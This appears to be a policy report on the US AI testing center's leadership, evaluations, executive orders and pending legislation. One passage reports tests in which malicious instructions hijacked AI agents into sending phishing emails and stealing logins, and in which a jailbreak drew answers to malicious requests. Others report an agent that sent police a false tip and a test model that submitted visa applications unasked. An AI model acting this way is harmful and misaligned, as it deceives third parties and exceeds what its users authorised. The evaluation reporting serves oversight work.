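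The center makes its budget go further by using other organizations' help and tools. Universities and other federal agencies have helped it build private tests, and one of its main cyber tests uses problems from a training platform at Arizona State University. It tests AI agents in Inspect, free software that the British institute developed. This is sensible, and NIST has long worked with outsiders in much the same way. But the center can't get a team of senior specialists this way when it needs to examine several new models in one month, and frontier developers now release models at about that rate.

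### Directors

Raimondo named Elizabeth Kelly, an economic adviser to Biden, as the first director in early 2024, and Elham Tabassi of NIST as chief technology officer (NIST, *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*). Kelly left in February 2025, a few weeks after Trump took office. New presidents commonly replace their predecessors' appointees, so her exit is weak evidence of hostility to the institute.

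In April 2026, the administration picked Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, to lead the center. He lasted four days, according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*. MeriTalk later cited a Washington Post report that the White House had him removed once it realized he had worked at Anthropic. Anthropic was then in a dispute with the Pentagon, which had labeled the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to allow unrestricted military use of its models.

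The Daily Signal, a conservative news site, cited sources who gave a gentler version. According to *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026), the Commerce Department had chosen Burns but selected someone else while he was still completing his new-employee paperwork. An official thanked him for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to move in a different direction.

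The accounts differ on who made the decision and whether Burns had actually started. Both could still be mostly true, since the White House may have objected and left the department to find a replacement. But the department's version doesn't explain why anyone changed their mind. The AP later reported that Burns was hired and then fired, which is closer to the Post's version. That version seems more likely overall, though it implies remarkably careless vetting, because Burns's time at Anthropic was publicly known.

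If the Post is right, the episode matters for other appointments too. Only a few companies build frontier models, so many of the people best qualified to test the models have worked at one of those companies. The British institute has hired several such people into senior jobs. The US center will have fewer candidates to choose from if a quarrel between the White House and a company rules out that company's former staff.

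Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, had the opposite kind of background. He knew how to run a federal science program and posed no political problem. He had spent years at the Office of Naval Research, directed the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term, and worked for three years as a vice president at MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the government. Just before his appointment he was advising the deputy commerce secretary, according to *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026).

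He resigned in July after three months. The administration gave no reason, but a Commerce official said it had always intended his appointment to be temporary, according to Axios' *Trump AI security agency head resigns*. That may be true, but in April the department's spokesman had called him the "next Director" and praised his scientific leadership without suggesting that the appointment was temporary.

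Arvind Raman, a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, became the center's acting director. He had taken over as director of NIST only three weeks earlier and has been doing both jobs since. The department said in July that it expected to name a permanent director in the coming weeks. Sixteen weeks later, on 8 November, the AP reported that the center still had none, and no appointment has become public since.

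An acting head can keep the tests running, but he is in a weaker position to ask Congress for money or to refuse an improper request from the White House, particularly when he also has a whole agency to run. Lutnick also seems to have wanted others to help manage the center. Around April, the month Fall was appointed, he invited two White House officials to co-manage it, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relayed a report by The Information. By October the administration was planning to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House.

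### The DeepSeek evaluations

The center published its first major test of Chinese models on 30 September 2025. It compared three models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose models anyone can download, with four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. The test used 19 benchmarks (standard sets of tasks or questions). NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the best American model beat DeepSeek's best on almost every benchmark. The gap was largest in software engineering and hacking, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks. One American model cost 35% less on average for similar performance.

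In the security tests, the testers gave AI agents malicious instructions meant to divert them from the user's task. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely to obey as those built on the American frontier models. In the simulation, some sent phishing emails or stole login details. With a common jailbreak, the same DeepSeek model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

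These numbers matter most to a business that wants to build a product on DeepSeek. They are less useful for judging the risk from dangerous users, since anyone who downloads an open model can remove its safeguards. The center also found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. That finding is useful, but a test built around one government's propaganda was always likely to make other countries' models look better.

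In May 2026 the center published a more careful study of a newer model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. By DeepSeek's own figures, the model matched American models released about two months earlier. The center tested it on nine benchmarks in five fields, including tasks that DeepSeek could not have seen in advance, and concluded that it was about eight months behind. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* explains the method.

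The method comes from school examinations. It treats each model as a student with an ability θ and each task as a question with a difficulty δ. The chance that a model solves a task is σ(θ − δ), where σ converts the difference into a probability. A model has an even chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its ability. The center estimated θ for each model from its results and converted it to a scale on which every 200 points triples the odds of success. The eight-month lag comes from comparing the trends of the best Chinese and American models, using results for 35 models.

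DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the strongest American model in the comparison, scored 1,260. The 460-point gap means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are about 12.5 times DeepSeek V4's. On a task DeepSeek V4 would solve half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

The overall scores hide large differences between fields. On three sets of competition mathematics, DeepSeek V4 got 96% or 97%, about the same as GPT-5.5. It did much worse than GPT-5.5 on the center's hacking test (32% against 71%) and on PortBench, a private test of rewriting software in another programming language (44% against 78%). The center gives each field equal weight, so different fields or weights would produce a different lag.

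The result is fairly credible because the center committed to its benchmarks beforehand, so it could not pick the ones on which DeepSeek did badly. It also reproduced DeepSeek's published score on one science test, which makes it unlikely that a faulty setup held the model back. But outsiders can't check PortBench, and the center estimated DeepSeek's score on the hacking test from only part of that test. NDTV's complaint that the center has revealed little about how it evaluates models seems too harsh for this study, though it's fair for most of the center's work.

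In his AI Action Plan of July 2025, Trump had directed the center to publish evaluations of Chinese frontier models, and both studies served that aim. The South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (2025) repeated the phrase "adversary AI", which Lutnick also used when he announced the results. He then called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted", a much broader claim than tests of one company's models can support. The results also suited American developers, who compete with DeepSeek and supply the center with models.

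The center also published findings favorable to Chinese models. By May 2026 DeepSeek V4 was cheaper than the closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks, whereas DeepSeek had compared poorly on cost in the earlier study. In a December 2025 test, another Chinese model, Kimi K2 Thinking, scored slightly higher than GPT-5 on one set of mathematics problems. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* also showed that the model was heavily censored in Chinese but much less so in English. The administration chose what the center should study, but there is little sign that it dictated the results.

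The evaluations don't seem to have changed policy much either. Officials had considered restricting Chinese models, but as of July 2026 those who feared harm to innovation had stopped each proposal, according to Straight Arrow News. The release of a stronger Chinese model, Kimi K3, revived the debate. Meanwhile, American businesses had kept switching to Chinese models, largely because of the price. On OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, Chinese models' share of weekly US use had stayed above 30% since February, up from an average of 11% the year before.

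The center can test an open Chinese model and write about it without asking the developer, but it needs American companies' cooperation to work on their unreleased models. Its best-known reports were about Chinese models. As a result, even before the center stopped publishing its evaluations in 2026, the public could learn in some detail how easily DeepSeek's agents followed a hacker's instructions, but much less about unreleased American models.

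## Who directs US model testing: the White House, the security agencies and the center

Lutnick had made the US center the AI industry's main government contact for testing. On 2 June 2026, Trump gave the security agencies the most sensitive part of that work, measuring how well models can hack, in Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026).

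### Executive Order 14409

Section 3 of the order gave the treasury secretary and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) 60 days to develop a "classified benchmarking process", a secret set of tests that measure a model's cyber capabilities. The NSA is the Pentagon agency that intercepts foreign communications and helps protect classified networks. The two officials were to work with the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian government systems and essential services such as electricity and water.

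The NSA director decides whether a model's capabilities pass the threshold for a "covered frontier model", after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the director of CISA. The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), stressed that this puts an intelligence agency in charge rather than a civilian body such as NIST.

The Treasury is a reasonable choice for this work because banks are obvious targets for hackers. The order also told the treasury secretary to form a clearinghouse through which agencies and companies would coordinate the search for software flaws and the release of patches. The deadline for the clearinghouse was 2 July, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

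The order gives the center a very small role. It doesn't name the center, and it mentions NIST's director only once, where it requires the three officials to consult the commerce secretary about the tests through the director. The NSA director doesn't have to consult NIST before deciding that a model is covered. The Congressional Research Service's list of agencies responsible for the benchmarking leaves out the Commerce Department.

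However, the order does not forbid the center to publish or cancel its agreements with developers. Section 3 covers only cyber capabilities, so tests for chemical and biological risks, or for loss of control, stayed with the center by default.

The rules on sharing results are vague. The three officials can share assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate", and the order makes no provision for telling the public. Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, took the order to mean that the NSA director decides what to share. The wording doesn't clearly support him, since it seems to let the NSA director decide only the threshold. The center has no authority over the results on either reading.

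The same three officials had to design a voluntary framework for developers. A company could ask the government whether a model it was still developing would count as covered. If so, it could give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners". The government would help choose these partners, which would use their early access to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. For example, a bank might use the model to find holes in its own systems before criminals could use it to find them. Trump added that nothing in Section 3 authorizes a mandatory license for releasing AI models.

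A hacking benchmark measures what a model can do when a tester asks it to, but several of the incidents in 2026 involved AI agents doing things nobody had asked for. In one case, an agent sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher who studies how to evaluate agents, told the AP that older tests check only the final result, such as whether an agent booked the right flight, so they can miss a huge mistake the agent made along the way. The NSA could get very good at measuring hacking ability without learning much about this kind of failure.

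### The halt on publishing

Cairncross, the national cyber director, helped halt the center's publications. The halt became public on 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order. The reason made public was national security, with little detail.

There is a decent case for some secrecy, mostly about hacking tests on American models. A hostile government could use public scores to see which American model is most worth stealing. If the NSA's threshold is classified, the center's results on similar tasks might also help outsiders estimate it. The case is much weaker for a Chinese model such as DeepSeek's, which anybody can download and test, and weaker still for a test of whether a model obeys a malicious instruction hidden in an email.

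Budd (2026) made a similar point when he wrote on 26 June to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the White House director of science and technology policy. He praised the center for exposing security flaws in DeepSeek's models and so helping American businesses avoid them, and he argued that publishing findings helps the whole research field. He accepted that the NSA's expertise was critical and that adversaries might steal or sabotage American technology. He wanted the NSA and the center to work together, and asked the White House to allow publication "to the extent possible".

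The request was mild and left the administration free to decide what was possible. Lutnick runs the center's parent department but only got a copy of it, so Budd evidently thought the decision lay with the White House.

More questions followed from Congress in August. In November the AP reported that the center had still not resumed publishing.

The AP's statement that the center "has stopped publishing its research" is too broad, though. In October the center published guidance on responding to AI incidents, which it wrote with the NSA and CISA, and a chemistry benchmark, which it developed with Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training and testing models. The halt seems to cover only evaluations of particular models. A hospital choosing between two new models, for example, can no longer look up which one the center found easier to hijack.

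The joint guidance also suggests that the security agencies still find the center useful. Budd had asked for this sort of cooperation, though there is no evidence that his letter caused it.

### Export controls as leverage

The center can't stop a company from releasing a model, but its parent department can use export controls to nearly the same effect. Lutnick's export controls on Anthropic in June led to the takedown of the company's Fable and Mythos models, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center*. Anthropic presumably had no quick way to check every user's nationality, so controls aimed at foreigners cut off nearly all users.

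Axios thought the controls had effectively created a licensing regime that might eventually reach other AI companies, yet Trump had just disclaimed any such regime in the executive order. The controls did not legally contradict the order, because the disclaimer covers only Section 3 and the department's export powers come from an act of Congress. Developers could still reasonably conclude that they had less freedom to refuse testing that was officially voluntary.

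The center's role was technical. Fall, then its director, held technical meetings in Washington while Lutnick was at the G7 summit discussing how to expand access to advanced models. According to Anthropic, the center's researchers also tested the company's safeguards. The center does not seem to have started the affair, however. Amazon had taken concerns about Anthropic's safety to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and a complaint from a large company may have carried more weight than anything the center had found by then. The center's findings therefore probably mattered more for lifting the controls than for imposing them.

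This gives the center some leverage, but only through Lutnick. A bad test result does a developer little harm if nobody acts on it, and Lutnick has shown that he might. But he can also impose or lift controls for commercial or diplomatic reasons, and the center has no formal say in whether he does. Export controls are also poorly suited to many of the risks the center studies, such as an agent that escapes its developer's control without leaving the country.

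### Who had influence in June

Formal powers only partly explain who had influence, so the table combines the roles in the executive order with Axios's account of the administration in mid-June.

| Official | Formal role in model testing | Activity around June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Howard Lutnick, commerce secretary | Oversees the center and export controls | Imposed controls on Anthropic; led talks on access to models |
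| Scott Bessent, treasury secretary | Helps develop the classified tests; forms the clearinghouse | Received Amazon's complaint; warned about Mythos's risk to finance |
| Joshua Rudd, NSA director | Decides which models count as covered | Absent from Axios' list of influential people |
| Sean Cairncross, national cyber director | Advises on the tests and on which models count | Held technical meetings; helped stop the center's publications |
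| Susie Wiles, White House chief of staff | Advises through Cairncross | Helped reopen contact with Anthropic |
| Ryan Baasch, National Economic Council | None in the order | Continued the work of David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan |

Wiles, a political strategist, had not usually dealt with AI day to day. She became involved because Bessent worried about what Mythos could do to the financial sector. His concern changed how the White House dealt with Anthropic, at least for a while. A testing office would want this kind of influence, but here it required a cabinet secretary whom the chief of staff trusted.

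Bessent and Cairncross were meanwhile at odds. Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved, while Bessent and his White House allies thought Cairncross had not acted urgently enough. A White House spokeswoman said the two were working closely together. Both have a formal role in the classified tests, so a quarrel between them could easily slow the testing.

Officials' personal standing also changes quickly. Lutnick had reportedly been out of favor for straying from the administration's message in interviews, and the confrontation with Anthropic restored his standing. The center's access to the president normally runs through Lutnick, so it probably rises and falls with him. Sacks had stepped back to join the president's science advisory council, and Krishnan and Thomas Lind, Cairncross's head of policy, were preparing to leave. Axios counted Lind's departure as a further loss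 of technical expertise. The center's staff would be an obvious choice to replace some of that expertise.

In October, press reports still described Bessent, Wiles and Cairncross as holding their posts. The latest news of the group, from 3 December, did not name the officials involved, so some of the three may have been replaced since October.

### The framework of August

CBS News (2026) reported that the White House finalized the voluntary framework in August but had not released it by 10 September. It isn't clear whether a public version has appeared since. The order outlines what the framework should contain, but does not show what companies agreed to or whether the center tests anything under it.

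Some of this secrecy is hard to justify. Publishing the exact threshold might help an attacker, but publishing the procedure for submitting a model would not. The government also wants banks and utilities to apply for early access, so they need to know how to qualify.

In October the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) complained that there were still no established criteria for trusted partners. Its author, Mingyan Liu, also objected that the NSA director both sets the standard for a covered model and judges whether a model meets it. If the NSA makes a mistake, nobody outside has the information to catch it. (This slightly overstates the NSA's control, since the Treasury and CISA help develop the tests.)

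Liu proposed that research centers with government contracts, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, check the assessments before the security agencies decide. These centers already have secure buildings and staff with security clearances, and they don't depend on AI companies for money. NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners after consulting the NSA and CISA.

The proposal would make the process more independent of developers, but less so of the Pentagon. The Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would choose the assessors and already pays them, so they might hesitate to tell the NSA that its threshold is wrong. The US center is arguably somewhat more independent of the NSA because it is in another department, although the White House has shown that it can silence the center too. Liu's extra step would also take time, which matters when the government has a model for at most 30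 days.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" on 4 October, days after he met the heads of the largest AI companies, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). It is a task force of officials who have other jobs. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. He used to run the Securities and Exchange Commission and has mentioned the agency's approach to risk management as a model for AI.

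The Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* lists three vice chairs: Andrew Ferguson, who heads the Federal Trade Commission (FTC); Emil Michael, the Pentagon's undersecretary for research and engineering; and Scott Kupor, who directs the government's personnel office. Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth are also members. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) names Bessent as a member too. Sacks and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, take part from outside government. None of the people named in these reports works at the center or at NIST, though the full list may be longer.

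Most of what the public knows about the charter comes from a copy that the Wall Street Journal and Politico obtained. UA.News' *Trump announces creation of Super Intelligence Force in US*, which relayed a summary by the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle, reported that the White House had released no official details of the group's powers. The charter asks for a report to Trump and Wiles within 120 days on the risks of AI, including cyberattacks and threats to civil liberties, and on the dangers of too much regulation. The Force will also consider whether the law should require AI companies to tell the government about security breaches and successful jailbreaks.

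The group adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*), so the report is due around 12 February 2027. It also commissioned the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology to study AI risks, covering cybersecurity, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". The last topic goes beyond the June order. The center has expertise in all three, but Sacks, who is wary of heavy testing, sits on the council.

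The Force's leaders also warned AI companies that they would not tolerate late reports of incidents. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that their first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Michael is to build a reporting system to warn the government early about hacks, jailbreaks and similar problems. But the first meeting did not discuss new laws or rules, and without them the system depends on companies choosing to report. A warning from the director of national intelligence may persuade them to do so for a while, especially after what happened to Anthropic in June.

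Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, told the Associated Press that choosing Clayton and Michael framed model safety as a national-security matter. He feared the framing would justify secrecy and push aside privacy, civil rights and consumer protection. His concern fits the publication halt and the unpublished framework. The charter's mention of civil liberties counts somewhat against it, as does Ferguson's role as vice chair, because the FTC is a consumer-protection agency. The February report should show more clearly how much these subjects matter to the group.

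Congress has had little involvement in the Force so far. Politico reported that several influential Republican senators had not heard about it before the announcement. Lori Trahan, a Democratic representative, complained that Congress had not authorized it. Trump could therefore dissolve it without Congress.

Its relationship to the center is also unsettled. Kupor said in October that the government was "not just going to sit around and wait for the companies" to report on their own work. MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* reports that he suggested private auditors could report to company boards while officials could still check compliance. The center would be a natural choice to do those checks, since it already has testing agreements with most of the leading developers.

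The Force has made more progress on the auditors. On 3 December its members met SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, which had signed the White House's voluntary AI accord in September. The companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls a month later. By then each should also aim to have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

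These are useful commitments with dates that outsiders can check. But a company pays its own auditor, can usually replace it, and decides what the auditor sees. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology nonprofit, asked what role government testing would have if companies hire their own evaluators. The government could test the auditors' conclusions on a sample of models, much as a tax authority doesn't rely entirely on a company's accountant. The government would need people who can repeat the tests, and someone would have to assign the center this job.

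### Reporting informally to the White House

Two former officials familiar with the center's informal conversations with the White House, which were still going on in November, told the Associated Press about them. The officials withheld their names to protect current staff from reprisals. The AP did not say which White House office was involved. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about the center and talked about the Super Intelligence Force instead.

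Two anonymous sources are modest evidence, but their account fits earlier reports that Lutnick had invited White House officials to help manage the center and that some of the center's officials would move to the White House. These accounts may share some sources, so they may not be fully independent. It still seems likely that the White House was taking closer control, though the exact arrangement is uncertain.

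The AP described the center as "an independent division of the Commerce Department", which is misleading. In US law, an independent agency is usually one that Congress has placed outside the departments or whose leaders the president can't freely dismiss. The center is a component of NIST, as Budd wrote, and no statute protects it. Lutnick can therefore give it instructions, and Trump can do so through him. A request to brief the White House was thus probably lawful, and in many administrations it would be routine.

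The informality is more troubling than the closeness. A written arrangement would identify who receives the findings and who can ask for changes, and Congress could request the document and question the people named in it. Under an informal arrangement, a White House aide could suggest leaving out an awkward result, and the center's staff would have to guess whether this was advice or an order. The public-records law also doesn't cover some White House offices, so a finding sent only to one of them may be harder to obtain than one in NIST's files.

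The AP gave no example of the altered or muted findings that critics feared. But the publication halt makes such changes very hard to detect, because outsiders can't compare what the center found with what the White House later claimed. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the AP she hoped for nonpartisan or bipartisan experts who would serve the public. The ability of the center's experts to do this depends partly on their job security, and the former officials evidently thought current staff had something to fear.

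The center could plausibly gain the prominence that others hoped for, since the Force needs technical advice and its known members are mostly lawyers, politicians and investors. Extra money is less certain, because Congress sets the center's spending limit. The White House can request more, but senators may be reluctant to pay more for tests whose results they aren't allowed to see.

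## Bills to create or secure a US safety office by law

Some members of Congress want to codify the existing US center, or write it into law, and keep its role advisory. Others want an office with power over developers. None of their bills had become law by early December 2026.

| Bill | Office and department | Duties and powers | Head, money and hiring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, December 2024 | AI Safety Review Office, Commerce | Review the most capable models before deployment | Under secretary whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms |
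| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, September 2025 | Evaluation program, Energy | Test models; developers must take part before they deploy | Energy secretary in charge |
| American Leadership in AI Act, April 2026 | Existing center, NIST | Research, evaluations and voluntary standards; no new enforcement power | NIST director or a designee; $10 million for 2027 |
| Great American AI Act (draft), June 2026 | Existing center, Commerce | Evaluations and voluntary standards; license private auditors | Commerce secretary appoints director; $100 million a year for 2027–2029, plus fees; higher pay for experts |
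| AI Security and Innovation Act, June 2026 | Existing center with a new name, NIST | Research and evaluation | $20 million a year for 2027–2032; cap on technical experts |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | New under secretary, Commerce | License private auditors; commerce secretary can suspend a model | Commerce secretary appoints under secretary |

### Compulsory testing

Mitt Romney, then a Republican senator from Utah, introduced the 2024 bill with four colleagues. They were worried about models that could help someone carry out cyberattacks or build biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended about two weeks later. It is the only one of the six that would have required the Senate to confirm the head of the office. Senators could have questioned a nominee in public about handling pressure from the White House, though a president can still fire an under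 secretary.

A 2025 bill from Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would put an AI testing program in the Energy Department, whose national laboratories already handle nuclear-weapons secrets. Developers would have to supply what the department asked for, including a model's code and its weights (the numbers it learns in training), or face fines of at least $1 million a day. They could not deploy a model until they complied, but a developer that cooperated fully could apparently still release a model that did badly in the tests. The department would send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, and the program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

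### Codification without new powers

Section 101 of the *American Leadership in AI Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), from California Democrat Ted Lieu, is much less demanding. The NIST director would establish the center if Congress funded it, and would run it personally or through a designee. The center's activities "may include" evaluating AI systems, so a director could stop testing models without breaking the law. The director would have to support research on safety risks and assess how AI could endanger economic or national security, but could probably do both through desk studies.

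The section would also put the center's weaknesses into law. It would give the center no new enforcement power and would not require companies to share data. If a company did share information, no federal, state or local agency could use it to regulate that company. The section would expire after six years.

The section would give the center's findings some protection by requiring the NIST director to make sure that staff follow scientific integrity policies, and that staff and outsiders can report violations anonymously. But the section doesn't require the center to publish anything, and the executive branch writes the integrity policies. Congress would get a yearly report on the center's budget and goals that wouldn't have to include test results.

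### The June markup

The U.S. House bill *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) has advanced furthest. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican with a graduate degree in AI, introduced it on 18 June with cosponsors from both parties. A week later the House Science Committee held a markup, where members amend a bill and vote on whether to send it to the full House.

The House Science Committee unanimously approved a measure to establish a federal AI security center, Roll Call reported in *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*. The measure would rename the Center for AI Standards and Innovation the Center for AI Security and Innovation, keeping the initials CAISI. The committee's text (House Science Committee, 2026) sets a deadline of 60 days after enactment for the section on establishing the center.

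Members were unanimous partly because they put off the hard questions. The bill authorizes $20 million a year for six years. Roll Call reported that Obernolte called this "insufficient" and offered an amendment for $100 million a year, then withdrew it because nobody yet knew the right amount. (The House Science Committee's record lists a withdrawn amendment on appropriations under Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, so the report may have mixed up the sponsors.) The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, thought funding should perhaps be even higher than the amendments proposed, but he wanted to avoid a figure that would hurt the bill's chances later (*Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup*). The leading members presumably approved $20 million because they expected colleagues elsewhere in Congress to object to more.

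That sum would be about a quarter of the British institute's budget, while $100 million would exceed it. Over six years the two authorizations add up to $120 million and $600 million, but appropriators would not have to provide either amount. If the appropriations act for fiscal 2027 repeated the 2026 limit, the center would get at most $10 million that year under either authorization.

An office can also receive money without an authorization, as the center has for three years. An authorization mostly helps by giving the center's supporters a figure to cite when the appropriations committees meet. It also lets them answer the complaint that Congress never approved the office.

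The bill also caps the number of "critical technical experts" the center can hire. Obernolte offered an amendment to remove the cap and withdrew that too. The cap could matter as much as the budget. With a cap of 30, for example, a center with $100 million would have to spend most of it on computing, contractors and other staff.

### How licensing auditors would make the center a gatekeeper

Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had released the much larger Great American AI Act as a discussion draft on 4 June. The bill would give the center a job that no other US office has. Trahan's office explains how this would work in its *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*.

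A developer with more than $500 million in revenue would have to write and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. It would then have to hire an "independent verification organization", a private auditor licensed by the center. The auditor would check whether the developer follows its framework and whether the framework is good enough. It would report to the center and could refer violations to the US attorney general. Developers would also have to tell the center about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if somebody could die or be seriously injured.

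The center would license the auditors that large developers need to comply with the law, though it would still not approve or reject models itself. It could turn away applicants whose methods it considered weak, and revoke the license of an auditor that had lost its independence or used obsolete methods. Because the draft protects auditors from claims for losses caused by a model they audited, a careless auditor's main risk would be losing its license.

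Companies would probably be more guarded with a center that oversaw their auditors. The draft also lets the center charge fees to auditors and large developers, so it would rely less on Congress for money and more on the companies it oversees. The commerce secretary would still appoint the director, so a secretary who wanted easier audits could choose a director who would license more lenient auditors.

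Some in the industry thought the draft went too far. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quoted a complaint about the draft's "aggressive auditing regime" and data-sharing requirements.

### The FRONTIER Act

Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Obernolte and Trahan split the draft into 11 bills so that each could go to the committee responsible for its subject. They introduced the part on catastrophic risk as the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

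The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would move licensing from the center to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. Only "very large" developers would need a licensed auditor. The bill defines these as companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years.

An auditor would lose its license if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem in a report and the developer had failed to fix it. That gives auditors a good reason to report the problems they find. The standard is vague, however, because protection is adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and two honest auditors could easily disagree about that. Catastrophic risk is, roughly, the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries,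 or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

The bill would also require an auditor that finds an imminent catastrophic risk to refer it to the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary, FRONTIER Act* (2026), a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary made a new finding. The developer could demand a hearing and go to court, and Congress would receive every order.

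Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, called the bill the most promising proposal so far for governing these risks, but he found two flaws. A company that had spent far more than $10 billion but earned nothing would escape the strictest tier, because a developer has to pass both the spending and earnings thresholds. And the under secretary could raise but not lower the computing threshold for a frontier model (10²⁶ operations), even if better methods later allowed equally dangerous models with less computing. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes licensed auditors, wanted the government to be able to push companies to fix gaps well before a catastrophe is imminent.

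King argued that Congress should fund the center heavily but leave licensing and enforcement to other officials. British MPs later proposed a similar split. But the under secretary would have 180 days to write three sets of rules, and the summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office mentions no money for the job. The new office would probably have to borrow experts from the center, which already has few.

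### The case for and against codification

The best argument for codification is that only Congress can abolish an office that Congress has created. A specialist thinking of leaving a company to join the center might then trust that the job will outlast the current commerce secretary. A statute can also do things that an executive decision can't, such as letting the center pay experts more than the normal civil-service scale. The draft Great American AI Act would do this. Congress could also question the director about how well the center was carrying out the duties listed in the statute. The unanimous vote suggests that codification, at least, is no longer very controversial.

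The strongest objection is that a statute can make a weak mandate harder to change. Under Lieu's bill, a later commerce secretary who wanted the center's findings to support regulation would be constrained by its ban on using information from companies. She would have to ask Congress to repeal a clause that the industry would defend, whereas today she could rewrite the center's tasks herself. Members of Congress might also feel they had dealt with AI safety and move on.

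A defender could reply that the mandate is already weak, so writing it into law gives up little and creates something to build on. That's convincing for a short bill that sets up the center and gives it duties, but much less so for the list of prohibitions in Lieu's bill. Companies may share more if they know regulators can't use the information, but a narrower promise of confidentiality could have much of the same effect. The six-year limit would at least force Congress to revisit the clause, though it would also put the center's existence back in doubt.

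Statutes also go out of date. The committee chose a new name for the center in June, but by autumn the administration had chosen a different one.

### The dispute over state laws

The Great American AI Act draft would also have barred states from regulating the development of AI models for three years, which quickly became its most unpopular provision. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) describes a letter against it from 203 lawmakers in 42 states. Unions objected too. MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws* reports that Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation called it "a generational mistake".

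Supporters wanted a single national standard. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, said that inconsistent state rules are hardest on small businesses (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). That concern is fair for AI rules in general but weaker for frontier safety, because a company that can afford to train a frontier model can also afford lawyers in several states.

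The FRONTIER Act would more narrowly bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan named laws in California, New York and Illinois as the target, although the word "new" might suggest that existing state laws would survive.

On 19 November Trahan released a summary of a rewritten bill that would let states keep rules stronger than the federal ones, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). This change removes most of the states' objection to the bill and probably most of the industry's reason to support it.

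The dispute is closely connected to funding, because a federal rule can only substitute for state rules if someone has the money to enforce it. If Congress barred state laws and then gave the licensing office only a few million dollars, frontier developers might face less oversight than before. The June codification bill avoided this problem by leaving state laws in place.

### What a statute would have changed in 2026

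Codification would have stopped the administration from closing the center, which it didn't try to do in 2026.

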